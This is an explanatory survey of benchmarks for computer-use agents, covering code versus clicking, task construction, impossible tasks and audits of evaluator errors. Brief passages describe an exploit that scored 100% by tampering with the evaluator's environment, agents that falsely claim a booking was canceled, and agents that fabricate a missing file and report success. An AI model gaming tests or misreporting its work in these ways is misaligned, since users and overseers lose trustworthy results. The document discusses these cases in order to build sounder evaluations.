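Agents that can write their own code aren't limited to a preset list of commands. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) tests CoAct, an agent that can both click and write code, using the same K2.6 model throughout. On OSWorld's office tasks, CoAct scored 77.58 with both methods, 68.90 with clicking alone and 55.62 with code alone. On the paper's own, much longer office tasks, it scored 13.77 with both, 0.78 with clicking alone and 14.41 with code alone.

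Clicking alone almost never worked on the long tasks, probably because small errors add up over so many actions. Code alone scored 0.64 points higher on these tasks than code and clicking combined, but that difference is too small to matter. The paper warns against concluding that code can replace clicking in general, and its OSWorld results support the warning.

*OSWorld 2.0* reports how agents worked when they could choose their own methods. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces, which let one program send requests directly to another. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% of its effort on this kind of work and about 37% on the visible interface. With one action per step, Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the tasks, about the same as GPT-5.5's 13.0%. GPT-5.5 was cheaper to run because it produced about a quarter as much text per task.

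The two models differed more in how often they scored zero, which GPT-5.5 did in 19% of its attempts and Opus 4.7 in 31%. MiniMax M3 scored zero in 45% of its attempts. It also had the highest share of effort going to switching back and forth between methods, at 24%. Qwen 3.7-Plus had the second-highest share, at 18%, and also one of the highest rates of zero scores.

*OSWorld 2.0* suggests that switching back and forth between code and windows can cause an agent to fail, but its behavior profiles are only descriptive, and the models differ in ability as well as style. An agent that can't make either method work will keep switching, so the switching may be a symptom of failure, and forcing MiniMax M3 to stick to code might not help it.

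Individual tasks show more clearly where direct editing goes wrong. GPT-5.5 overwrote the protected row in the purchase order by editing the workbook's underlying text. In Task 058, it produced rendered frames instead of the requested Morph effect in the office suite WPS. In a video-editing task, it made a video that resembled the target but didn't rebuild the editing timeline the user needed. The last two results might look right when played, but the user couldn't edit them as intended.

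Working through the window didn't guarantee success either. Opus 4.7 attempted the Morph effect in WPS itself but produced picture objects that only approximated it. Still, working through the window usually preserved the structure the program expected, as it did with the purchase order.

An agent should therefore find out what the user will do with the result before choosing a method. A script that reads the workbook is enough if a colleague only needs the correct total, but if the colleague will keep editing the workbook, the agent has to preserve its formulas, protected rows and formatting. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) recommends commands for files, settings and repetitive work, but describes them as less suitable for tasks that require visual judgment or use services without programmable access.

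### Tasks that use several Mac programs

Most of these comparisons don't separate tasks that cross between programs from those that don't. Fu and colleagues do so for 140 Mac tasks, which they ran with three kinds of agent. The first can only click and type. The second, Agent S3, can also hand work to a coding agent. The third, OpenClaw, has a command line, ready-made skills for particular jobs, and AppleScript, a language for controlling Mac programs directly.

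| Model | Clicking only | Agent S3 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.7% | 40.7% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 41.4% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.6% | 30.7% | 40.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 completed three times as many of these tasks with OpenClaw as it did by clicking, while GPT-5.4 did slightly better by clicking. Code and commands can therefore help a lot with cross-application work, but mainly when a model is weak at clicking. The frameworks also differ in their instructions and how they organize the work, so direct access to files and programs may not explain the whole gain.

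Fu and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's lead mostly to its skills. On tasks in the full benchmark without a ready-made skill, five of the eight models did worse with OpenClaw than by clicking. GPT-5.4 fell from 45.6% to 33.8%. But Opus 4.6 rose from 16.2% to 45.6% on the same tasks, almost as large a gain as on tasks with skills. Opus seems to have benefited from being able to use commands and scripts even without a ready-made skill.

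### Learning when to use which

Early tests showed that extra tools help only if the agent uses them well. In 2025, Jia and colleagues added 158 tools for seven programs to OSWorld. The tools raised the score of OpenAI's o3 from 8.3% to 20.4% with a limit of 15 steps, but the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet gained less, rising from 40.1% to 43.3% with a limit of 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20.5% with only the current program's tools available, but 15.5% with all 158 available at once.

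The paper also reports that no single model had a "tool invocation rate" above 36.3%, and concludes that models use tools too little. But this rate counts only successful attempts, so it can't exceed the completion rate. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 43.3% of tasks, so its 36.3% rate means it made the choice reviewers preferred in about 84% of its successes. It did worse when it had to combine tools, completing 16.7% of the tasks that called for four rounds of tools, compared with none by clicking alone.

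More recent work finds that a command line can even hurt performance. In *HybridCUA*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave four existing agents a command line, and their OSWorld scores fell by 2.5 to 11.5 percentage points. One agent, EvoCUA-32B, used it in only 0.15% of its steps. The score of Qwen3.5-9B, the small model that the researchers later trained, fell from 38.8% to 18.4%. It took fewer steps only because it failed sooner.

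Chen and colleagues first trained this model on examples of clicking, commands and a mixture of both. They then rewarded it for succeeding with commands when these offered a clear advantage, and for succeeding without them otherwise. They also penalized commands that failed to run. The trained model scored 53.6% in an average of 14.0 steps, while a similarly trained version that could only click scored 50.4% in 22.1 steps. The command line mainly improved speed here, saving about a third of the steps but adding only 3.2 points to the score.

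*OS-Helix* (2026) reports similar training for two larger models and compares them with untrained versions that could also use code. Training raised the models' overall scores by 16.25 and 14.43 points. Gains were almost the same on multi-application tasks, at 16.0 and 14.1 points, and about twice as large on office tasks. If better use of code helped mainly by avoiding handoffs between applications, the multi-application gains should have been larger than the overall gains.

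### When the code and the window disagree

Combining methods also creates a handoff between the agent's code and the program's window. This handoff can fail in Agent S3. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a main agent that operates the screen and can call a coding agent for calculations or bulk edits. The coding agent works for up to 20 steps, then returns a summary and a list of things to check. The main agent has to verify the result on the screen before it finishes.

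With GPT-5, Agent S3 scored 62.6% on OSWorld, compared with 57.9% for a version of its predecessor without separate planning. The main difference between them is Agent S3's coding agent, which also cut the average time per task from 1,133 to 891 seconds. Newer agents have since scored higher, but the handoff problem remains relevant.

In one task, the user wanted to hide spreadsheet rows containing "N/A". The coding agent hid them, but in one attempt the main agent didn't recognize the change, assumed the code had failed and started again by clicking. In another attempt, the main agent correctly verified the change and stopped. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also found cases where the main agent overwrote the coding agent's work.

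An open program can cause this confusion because it may keep showing the version of the file it loaded earlier. Agent S3's instructions therefore require the agent to close and reopen the whole program after a script changes a file. If the window contains unsaved work, the agent should save it before running the script. Otherwise it has to choose between losing that work and overwriting the script's changes.

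*Hybrid Computer Use* adds automatic checks for a related problem. Before a click, the system compares the current arrangement of windows with the last screenshot. If a window has moved or a dialog has opened, it blocks the click and returns a new screenshot. It also checks that a control from the accessibility tree still exists before using it. These checks might still miss an outdated spreadsheet, because a script can change the file on disk without changing the arrangement of windows.

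The system's results also show that windows still matter to agents that can write code. In tests with four models on OSWorld, nearly all of its gain over a competing interface came from tasks where the agent operated a window at least once. The agent didn't always need screenshots to operate windows. With GPT-5.4, removing screenshots and mouse control barely changed the score, from 65.6% to 66.1%, while removing the accessibility tree lowered it to 62.8%. All these versions could run code, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would have done without code.

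## How is a benchmark of cross-application tasks built?

To build a task, researchers need a plausible request, the files and accounts it involves, a computer they can restore after every attempt, and a definition of the finished result. Tasks that span several programs take more work to build because the contents of every program have to agree. If an email mentions an invoice, the invoice has to exist with the right name and total.

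### One task, from instruction to result

In WindowsWorld's logo task, mentioned earlier, the agent has to open an image called logo_raw.png in "the drawing tool", crop it to a square, and email it to a given address with the subject "Cropped Logo for Review". Li and colleagues store this instruction in a structured text file, along with the programs involved (Paint, Thunderbird and File Explorer), the condition for success and the four checkpoints.

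Before the agent starts, the image has to be on the computer and Thunderbird needs a working mail account. The agent doesn't download the image, although the instruction describes it as "downloaded". A language model generates many of WindowsWorld's files, but the model's published instructions cover only text files, spreadsheets and Word documents, so the image probably came from somewhere else.

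The task runs in a Windows virtual machine. The researchers publish a snapshot, a saved copy of the whole machine, so other people can start from the same point. Restoring the snapshot deletes the cropped image and undoes any changed settings. It can't unsend an email, so an evaluator that checked the recipient's inbox would need to distinguish the current run's email from those sent in earlier runs.

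The agent has 25 steps per task. Li and colleagues estimate that an expert needs at least 18 actions, on average, for tasks at this level. An agent that performs one action per step can therefore waste only about seven actions on a typical task. *OSWorld 2.0* allows 500 steps, and OS-Omni allows at least 300.

The required result is an email with the right subject and the square image attached. The instruction is to crop the image, but the success condition uses the word "resized". In Paint, an agent could meet the literal condition by squashing a wide logo into a square, but the user would get a distorted logo.

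One checkpoint also requires the file name logo_cropped.png, which the instruction doesn't mention, even though the language model that drafted the tasks was explicitly told not to put a specific value in a check unless it appeared in the instruction. Neither the automatic filters nor the human reviewers caught the error.

The checkpoints do handle another ambiguity well. "The drawing tool" could mean Paint or GIMP, since the machine has both. An agent that crops the logo in GIMP can still pass because the checkpoints describe results rather than clicks.

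### Drafting tasks with a language model

WindowsWorld began with 16 occupations, including accountant and software engineer. For each one, Li and colleagues listed the typical work and the programs people use to do it. They gave these lists to the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, which drafted tasks in English and Chinese. The model could search the web for pages to use, but only on approved open platforms such as GitHub and Wikipedia.

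Four automatic filters then processed the drafts:

- The first compared the meaning of the instructions and removed near-duplicates.
- The second checked that web addresses worked and that every file mentioned in an instruction appeared in the set-up.
- The third turned preparatory actions into conditions that a program can check. For example, "Open Excel" became a requirement that Excel is already open.
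- The fourth clarified the checkpoints.

Four postgraduate researchers reviewed the remaining tasks, at $1.50 per task. They rejected ambiguous instructions, subjective success conditions, and tasks that needed unavailable software or services. A language model generated the files only after this review, to avoid making files for rejected tasks. Tasks for the same occupation can share files, which helps keep the data consistent. The generated spreadsheets usually have 15 to 25 rows and must include some records that don't match the user's request, so an agent that copies every row will get the wrong answer.

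This method takes little effort, but language models tend to write tidy tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* also used a language model to generate ideas and found three recurring problems: unrealistic files, unrelated operations strung together, and scoring rules that overlooked other valid solutions. WindowsWorld's filters and reviewers address some of these problems, but the logo task shows that they don't catch everything.

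The finished benchmark has 39 single-program tasks, 80 that move through several programs in a fixed order, 50 that also require a decision or calculation, and 12 that are impossible to complete. Excel appears in 73 tasks, Thunderbird in 72 and Chrome in 70. The single-program label isn't always accurate, since one published example with that label asks the agent to find a page in Chrome and copy its first paragraph into Notepad.

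### Building long tasks by hand

A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. They learned each field by watching tutorials, reading documentation and trying the software, then looked for realistic tasks in Reddit discussions, online guides and their own jobs. The annotator who proposed a task also prepared its files, set up the computer and wrote the scoring program. A second annotator checked the proposal.

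The team also asked practitioners for tasks. Interviews produced good ideas but cost too much to do often. Questionnaires yielded few usable tasks, because people found it hard to judge how complex a task should be and rarely answered follow-up questions. Most tasks therefore come from people who studied a profession's software for the benchmark and who may have missed problems a practitioner would know about.

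The annotators used or adapted real documents where they could, and made the records for each task consistent with one another. In the expense claim, for example, the receipts match the bank charges.

The 31 web services run on the researchers' own servers. Before each attempt, a set-up program loads each site's starting data, such as the messages in an inbox. Afterwards, the evaluator reads the final data directly. Most sites have invented names, such as MailHub for a Gmail-like service and TeamChat for one like Slack, because agents can still reach the open web. If a site were called "Gmail", an agent that closed its tab might go to the real Gmail instead.

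A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, plays the user when an agent asks a question. It answers only from facts that the annotators wrote for that task. People checked its answers on 20 tasks and judged all of them reasonable. Emails or chat messages can also arrive while the agent is working, as in the purchase order task.

Each task then went through three rounds of testing. A coding agent wrote tests for the scoring program, two people completed the whole task independently, and several advanced AI agents attempted it. The team revised tasks that had problems and removed any that stayed ambiguous or impossible. The two human attempts at a typical task alone take more than three hours of work together, which helps explain why the benchmark has only 108 tasks.

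These tasks include less ordinary office work than the expense claim might suggest. Research, education and creative production make up more than 40% of the benchmark. Only ten tasks require LibreOffice's spreadsheet program, while 62 require a browser.

### Building the applications too

Shen and colleagues wrote 18 applications for OS-Omni, and 180 of its 300 tasks use them. Nine imitate consumer services such as shopping, banking and travel booking, and can run on several platforms. The other nine run in a browser and replace software that isn't available on every operating system, such as some spreadsheet, mail and 3D programs.

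These applications always start with the same accounts, products and messages. OpenBank, the imitation bank, also fixes the current date at June 1, 2026, so a transfer scheduled for "tomorrow" has the same date in every attempt.

Thirty computer science graduate students built the tasks in five stages:

1. Someone who knew the software wrote the instruction, set-up and evaluator.
2. Another person checked that the task was clear and possible.
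3. The team compared the number of steps people should need on each platform and adjusted tasks that were much harder or easier than the rest.
4. They ran a known correct solution to make sure the evaluator accepted it.
5. They tried incorrect results to make sure the evaluator rejected them.

The work took about 2,800 hours, or more than nine hours per task. The difficulty adjustment only partly succeeded. In tests with people, the average number of steps per task ranged from about 46 on Android to 89 on macOS. But the macOS tasks were the quickest, at 165 seconds compared with 207 on Android, so step counts may be a poor way to equalize difficulty.

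OS-Omni has 53 cross-application tasks. This figure appears to include the 12 that use both a desktop and an Android phone, because the benchmark's four main categories already add up to 300. In the desktop-and-phone tasks, the agent edits or creates a file in a phone app, moves it to the desktop, uses it in a LibreOffice document and sends results back to the phone.

Earlier versions of these tasks transferred the file automatically between two separate attempts, so they didn't test whether the agent could transfer it. Now the agent has to transfer the file itself, and it fails the task if it types commands for adb or scrcpy, two tools for controlling a phone from a computer.

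Both OS-Omni and *OSWorld 2.0* describe their tasks as "long-horizon", but people needed an average of 201 seconds for OS-Omni tasks on the five desktop and mobile platforms and a median of 1.6 hours for *OSWorld 2.0* tasks.

### Using real web software

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) built *SaaS-Bench* by installing 23 existing open-source web systems for work such as project management, finance and healthcare administration. These have real menus, permissions and business rules, which a simplified imitation may lack. The researchers keep the software versions fixed and restore the starting data before every task.

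A newly installed business system is empty, so the team filled each one with public datasets or invented records. A language model drafted the tasks, and human experts questioned and revised them. The experts looked for tasks that only appeared to connect several programs, such as parallel jobs with no link between them. They also carried out every task before accepting it.

*SaaS-Bench* has 106 tasks, 99 of which involve at least two applications. The agents work only in a browser and have no access to the file system, so they can't open a downloaded spreadsheet in a desktop program. The benchmark therefore tests how well agents carry information between services, such as a customer's details from a sales system to an accounting system, but provides little evidence about the move from browser to desktop.

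### What counts as crossing between programs

Most tasks in the first desktop benchmarks used a single application. OSWorld (Xie and colleagues) includes 101 cross-application tasks, along with 302 different starting states and 134 evaluation scripts. *Windows Agent Arena* (Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adapted OSWorld's framework to Windows. Its tasks cover 11 programs, but according to Li and colleagues' comparison, no task requires more than one.

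| Benchmark | Tasks | With several programs or services | Platform | Main way of creating tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 369 | 101 (27.4%) | Ubuntu | People edit material from online forums |
| Windows Agent Arena | 154 | None | Windows | Researchers adapt OSWorld's framework |
| WindowsWorld | 181 | 141 (77.9%) | Windows | A language model drafts, people select |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 | 70 (64.8%) | Ubuntu, with 31 local websites | Trained annotators draft and build |
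| OS-Omni | 300 | 53 (17.7%) | Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android, web | Graduate students design and test |
| SaaS-Bench | 106 | 99 (93.4%) | Web | A language model drafts, experts revise |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because the benchmarks count programs differently. WindowsWorld counts File Explorer, so the logo task has three programs even though the real work takes place in two. *OSWorld 2.0* leaves out file managers but counts each local website as a separate service, so an agent that copies a charge from the bank site into the expense site uses two services without leaving Chrome.

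In *OSWorld 2.0*, the instructions and set-up require several programs in 64.8% of tasks. The share rises to 75.9% if it includes programs that agents chose to use, such as a code editor for writing a script.

### Realism against repeatability

Live websites provide the most realistic tests, but their content changes. In one WindowsWorld task, the agent must summarize three projects from their GitHub pages. The projects' owners can rewrite those pages at any time, so agents tested a few months apart may see different text. Li and colleagues checked that the addresses worked when they built the tasks, but the pages may not exist later.

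They also kept many checkpoints general. For example, a checkpoint may require the agent to have calculated an average but not specify the correct value. Such a checkpoint still applies if the data changes, but the evaluator has no correct value to compare with the agent's answer.

Online accounts and live websites also make tasks hard to repeat, because an inbox accumulates messages, a website may block automated visitors, and researchers can't publish a working bank login. The original OSWorld seems to need live internet access for some tasks, since OSWorld's *Installation* guide has separate instructions for Google accounts and for proxies, which route internet traffic through another computer. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) nevertheless describes the original OSWorld as repeatable without that access.

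Local websites avoid most of these problems, but they also remove obstacles that agents would meet at work. OS-Omni's imitation shop involves no real payment or personal account, so an agent that can order from it may still get stuck at a real shop that sends a security code to the user's phone. Researchers can put some obstacles back, as *OSWorld 2.0* does with its moving pop-up, but only those they think of.

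Desktop software brings licensing problems. Anyone running OS-Omni has to activate Windows themselves and needs Apple hardware for the macOS and iOS tasks. OS-Omni uses LibreOffice for documents and spreadsheets, even on Windows. This makes the tasks easier to share, but the results may not carry over to Excel. WindowsWorld uses Word, Excel and PowerPoint, so it is closer to what many offices use.

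Fixed tasks make it fair to compare two agents, but they become a less reliable measure over time. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* notes that each OSWorld task always has the same starting state and goal. A developer could train an agent on the published tasks, even by accident, and its score would then overstate how well it handles new work. Shen and colleagues plan to limit the effect of leaked tasks by publishing new sets of 300. Each set will be harder than the last, so a lower score on the next one won't mean that agents have become worse.

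Corrections to a benchmark can also change scores. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore freezes the tasks, websites, code and machine images in each release, and publishes a new release when something needs fixing. Its main experiments all use the June 24, 2026 release. Scores from different releases shouldn't be ranked together.

### Tasks that nobody can finish

Some tasks are impossible on purpose, and the correct response is to report failure. OSWorld has 30 of them, about 8% of its tasks, and WindowsWorld has 12. The agent might need a missing file, a dead web page or an account it can't log into.

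In one WindowsWorld example, the agent has to download config_template.json from a project on Gitee, a code-hosting site, but neither the project nor its owner exists. Creating a file with that name and reporting success is worse than failing, because the user may rely on the invented settings.

A score on impossible tasks means little by itself, since an agent that always gives up would get full marks. UiPath's agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, correctly rejected half of WindowsWorld's impossible tasks, but completed about 3% of the single-program tasks and none of the feasible ones with several programs. Li and colleagues explain that it often judged tasks incomplete. WindowsWorld also has only 12 impossible tasks, so each one changes the score by more than eight points.

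Impossible tasks that depend on the live web can become possible. For example, someone could register the missing Gitee account and create the project. Ordinary tasks probably become impossible more often, because a page they need disappears. An agent that correctly reports the missing page will then fail the task.

*OSWorld 2.0* and OS-Omni leave out impossible tasks. Six *OSWorld 2.0* tasks instead have a gap or contradiction that the agent should raise with the simulated user. This is closer to normal work, where someone who can't find a report would ask a colleague for it. But an agent can do well on these six tasks and still keep trying at a task that no answer or document would make possible.

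### Downloads, default applications and Protected View

The Google Sheets export described earlier involves a download, a default application and often Protected View. Benchmarks test downloads to some extent, but WindowsWorld, *OSWorld 2.0* and OS-Omni describe how they prepare their computers without mentioning default applications or Protected View.

WindowsWorld's rules allow tasks in which the agent downloads something and then works on it, but the paper's table of sample tasks includes only two downloads, both in impossible tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents can download files from the local websites, although some tasks start with downloaded files already in place. OS-Omni can check downloads in its browser tasks. For desktop programs, its set-up usually supplies the documents and may also open the right program. An agent that starts with a spreadsheet already open doesn't have to notice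 which program opens it by default.

Of the four benchmarks from 2026, only WindowsWorld uses Microsoft Office on Windows, so Protected View can't appear in the others. Even in WindowsWorld, a file that a set-up program writes to the disk normally lacks the label that browsers add to downloaded files, so Excel would open it ready for editing.

An agent that downloads an Office file during a WindowsWorld task could still see the yellow bar, but Li and colleagues don't report a case. It would be simple to test this directly by having an agent download a workbook from a local website in Chrome, open it in Excel, change one cell and save it. The researchers would have to check that Chrome attaches the internet label, because Office may not treat a site on the same machine as part of the internet.

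## How is success scored, and how often is the score wrong?

A benchmark score depends on the evaluator, the program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. In one audit of attempts that benchmark evaluators had marked as failures, about 15% of the marks were wrong.

### Three ways to score an attempt

A program can score a task by inspecting the computer after the agent stops. In OSWorld, Xie and colleagues wrote a script for each task that checks the files and settings the agent leaves behind. For the sales request, a script could open the workbook attached to the sent email and compare three cells with the correct figures. It would catch an agent that forgot to save, but it could fail an agent that put the right figures one row below the cells it checks.

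An evaluator can also award partial credit for reaching checkpoints. An agent that finds and saves the sales figures but never sends the email scores higher than one that never opens the browser.

The third option is to have an AI model judge the screenshots. This suits results that vary too much for a script to check, such as the wording of an email. But screenshots show only what appeared on the screen, so an unsaved workbook can look finished.

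Benchmarks often combine these methods. WindowsWorld uses a model to judge its checkpoints, while *OSWorld 2.0* mostly uses programs.

### Four checkpoints out of five

Li and colleagues give each attempt at a feasible WindowsWorld task two scores:

`S_int = (1/|C|) × Σ J(τ, c_k)`

`S_final = J(τ, s_T)`

S_int is the share of checkpoints met, and S_final is 1 for success or 0 for failure. C is the task's set of checkpoints, |C| is the number of checkpoints, and c_k is one of them. The trajectory is τ, and the required final state is s_T. J is the judge model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, which outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no.

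Suppose the sales task has five checkpoints: the agent has opened the sales page, entered the figures in the workbook, saved it, attached it to an email, and sent the email. An agent that does everything except send the email gets:

`S_int = (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.8`

`S_final = 0`

A developer can see from the 0.8 that the agent nearly finished, but the colleague still has no figures. The formula also gives every checkpoint the same weight, so opening a web page counts as much as sending the email.

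The two scores can differ even more when the checkpoints don't match the final condition. In WindowsWorld's logo task, the last of four checkpoints requires an email with the right subject and the cropped image attached, but no checkpoint requires the agent to send it. An agent that leaves the email as a draft can score 1 for checkpoints and 0 for final success. An agent that sends the correct image under another file name could score 0.5 for checkpoints and 1 for final success, because two checkpoints require the name logo_cropped.png.

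Reports need to state which score they use. The best set-up on WindowsWorld averaged 50.3% on checkpoints and 20.4% on final success. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for OSWorld 2.0 lists Claude Opus 5 with a partial score of 77.7% and a completion rate of 44.3%.

### Testing a model judge against people

To test their judge, Li and colleagues had two people grade attempts at 100 tasks with 518 checkpoints. They compared the judge's answers with the verdicts the two people agreed on, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

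`κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)`

Here p_o is the share of cases in which the judge and the people agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because most attempts fail. If only 20% succeed, a judge that marks every attempt as a failure agrees with people 80% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

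WindowsWorld's judge agreed with human graders with a kappa of 0.87 for checkpoints (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.91) and 0.83 for final verdicts (0.67 to 0.95). If the judge and the graders each passed 20% of attempts, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.83 would mean that they agreed about 95% of the time. The remaining five or six disagreements per 100 tasks could noticeably change a score based on only 20 successes.

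Many of the judge's errors came from windows hiding the result. It missed results after a window switch, and it sometimes gave undeserved credit because the action history suggested success while another window covered the actual state.

*OSWorld 2.0* relies less on model judgment. It averages 27.25 checkpoints per task and checks them against the final state, so the agent can meet them in any order. Model judgment contributes 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score for any one task. The model answers specific yes-or-no questions, such as whether an edited image meets the visual requirements. Before using a judging prompt, the researchers test it on correct results and incorrect ones that look similar.

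### An audit of 150 failures

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 published attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They sorted them into four groups:

- **Genuine failure:** the agent didn't do what the task required.
- **Evaluator error:** the agent succeeded, but the evaluator rejected the result.
- **Broken task:** the agent couldn't have succeeded, because of a fault in the task or its environment.
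- **Unclear:** the published record didn't contain enough evidence to decide.

Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently reviewed every attempt, including its screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the attempts without seeing the models' answers. These were the 74 attempts where the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and 30 where they agreed. The human reviewers determined the final labels for those 104, and the rest kept the label the models had agreed on.

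| Benchmark | Failures audited | Evaluator errors | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| Total | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Evaluator errors made up 10.7% of the sample and broken tasks 4.7%. Another 3.3% were unclear, leaving 122 genuine failures.

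The causes varied by benchmark. OSWorld's scripts rejected eight solutions that reached the goal in a valid but unexpected way, and one OSWorld task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery information. WebArena's evaluator compares answers with expected text, and it rejected a correct list of five book recommendations from a forum. AssistantBench uses questions about the live web, and one agent looking for a restaurant ran into a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA.

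WorkArena, which tests office tasks in the business software ServiceNow, had no wrong verdicts in the audit's sample. Its evaluator checks specific records and fields, which leaves less room for interpretation than judging a written answer. But 24 attempts are too few to show that the evaluator is free of errors.

The overall figure of 15.3% is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0% that accounts only for sampling error. Among the 104 attempts that people reviewed, Claude Sonnet judged 7.7% to be wrongly marked, while one group of people put the figure at 20.2%. This set included every case on which the models disagreed, so more disagreement than usual was likely. The overall estimate is also specific to this mix of benchmarks and may not apply to newer ones.

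When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its verdicts and found 8 evaluator errors instead of 14. Claude Sonnet changed 13 verdicts and found 6 errors instead of 10. Researchers who publish only a list of actions therefore make their own scoring mistakes harder to find.

The audit also looked for the earliest decisive mistake in each of the 122 genuine failures. Problems with checking results or responding to feedback accounted for 39.3%, planning for 35.2%, and carrying out actions for 13.9%. The remaining failures were ambiguous or fit none of these groups. The most common single problem was repeating an action that had no effect. One WorkArena agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". Dong and colleagues attributed only two failures to lost information, but most of the audited tasks are much shorter than the expense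 claim in *OSWorld 2.0*.

### What the errors would do to a score of 70%

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and the benchmark reports that it completed 70. If the audit's rates apply to the other 30, evaluator error accounts for about 3.2 of them:

`30 × 0.107 ≈ 3.2`

Correcting those verdicts would raise the score to about 73.2%. Broken tasks account for another 1.4 failures per 100 tasks. The agent didn't complete those tasks, so they shouldn't count as successes, but a fair score would exclude them. That leaves 73.2 successes in 98.6 valid tasks, or about 74.2%.

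These error rates probably change with the agent's ability. If they stayed the same, they would matter more for weaker agents. An agent scored at 20% has 80 recorded failures per 100 tasks, and evaluator error would hide about 8.5 successes among them. But a weak agent that never gets near a solution produces few correct results for the evaluator to reject. For a strong agent, wrongly rejected solutions could make up a much larger share of the few remaining failures.

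These corrections only raise the score, because the audit covered only failures. If the evaluator had also wrongly passed 5% of the 70 recorded successes, the score would fall by 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.2 points gained. Dong and colleagues say the successes still need to be audited. Until then, it isn't clear whether these benchmarks understate or overstate what agents can do.

### Looking for undeserved credit

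Before release, *OSWorld 2.0* checks its evaluators for rules that could fail correct work and for gaps that could let incorrect work pass. If a rule penalizes harmless differences in formatting, the researchers loosen the check, clarify the instruction or remove the task. An example of a gap would be a task that asks for the shortest walking route when the evaluator checks only the places along the way. An agent could pass by submitting a driving route through the same places.

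Coding and command-line benchmarks show why such checks matter. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, which tests whether AI systems can fix real software problems, and discarded 68.3% of them. Researchers then drew a set of 500 from the rest, but a year later 26 of those still had tests that accepted wrong fixes. The paper also cites an exploit that scored 100% on three benchmarks without solving any tasks. It worked because the evaluator ran its tests in an environment that the agent could change, and then accepted the output.

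As in OS-Omni, Zhang and colleagues tested evaluators with attempts they already knew to be right or wrong. They used a correct solution, an empty attempt, and correct solutions with slight damage, such as a deleted line or a corrupted output file. They also removed individual checks from the evaluator to see whether any test attempt would reveal the gap. For the sales task, a researcher could submit a correct email, no email, an email with last month's workbook, and an email with a single wrong figure, and the evaluator would need repair if it passed any but the first.

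They also recommend trusting the final state over the agent's own account when the two conflict. An agent can write that it canceled a booking when it didn't, but the booking database will show that the booking is still active.

Two other 2026 papers report evaluator errors outside desktop work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, on rebuilding old software, reports 28 evaluator defects in its own tests. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the AI model in all but one case. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* tested an evaluator on 1,200 prepared results. It accepted three of 800 wrong ones and rejected six of 400 correct ones. These error rates are low, but prepared mistakes may be easier to catch than those an agent makes while trying to pass.

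### Following each subgoal

Checking only the final state also leaves out how the agent got there. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing 305 Linux tasks into 2,814 subgoals, an average of 9.2 per task. Each subgoal depends on earlier ones. In one example, the agent has to open a presentation, add a slide at the end, change its title and save the file under a new name.

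A language model drafted the subgoals, and people corrected them. Annotators then went through recorded attempts and noted, for each step, which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. This took more than 5,000 hours.

Having people review every new agent is too slow, so Wang and colleagues use GPT-5.6-Sol to judge attempts. It receives the full record of each attempt, which can include hundreds of screenshots. Its judgments of whether the agent had completed a subgoal matched the human labels 94.1% of the time, close to the 95.6% for a second human reviewer. It was much worse at recognizing impossible subgoals, so the final score uses human judgments of which subgoals are possible.

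An agent completes a task if it completes every possible subgoal. The judge's 94.1% accuracy is for single subgoals, so it doesn't show how often the verdict on a whole task is right. If errors were independent, the judge would get all nine subgoals right in only about 58% of nine-subgoal tasks. Errors probably cluster in difficult tasks, so the real figure may be higher.

| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks completed, four or more programs | Possible subgoals completed |
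|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 83.5% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 70.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 74.8% | 70.6% | 93.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 55.1% | 58.7% | 78.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 30.3% | 52.5% |

GPT-5.6-Sol completed more subgoals than either Claude model but slightly fewer tasks, which suggests that its misses were spread over more tasks. Its own scoring placed it below four other models on completed tasks, so there is no obvious sign of bias toward its own work. Each model ran only once, and Opus 4.8's two-point lead over Opus 5 amounts to six tasks.

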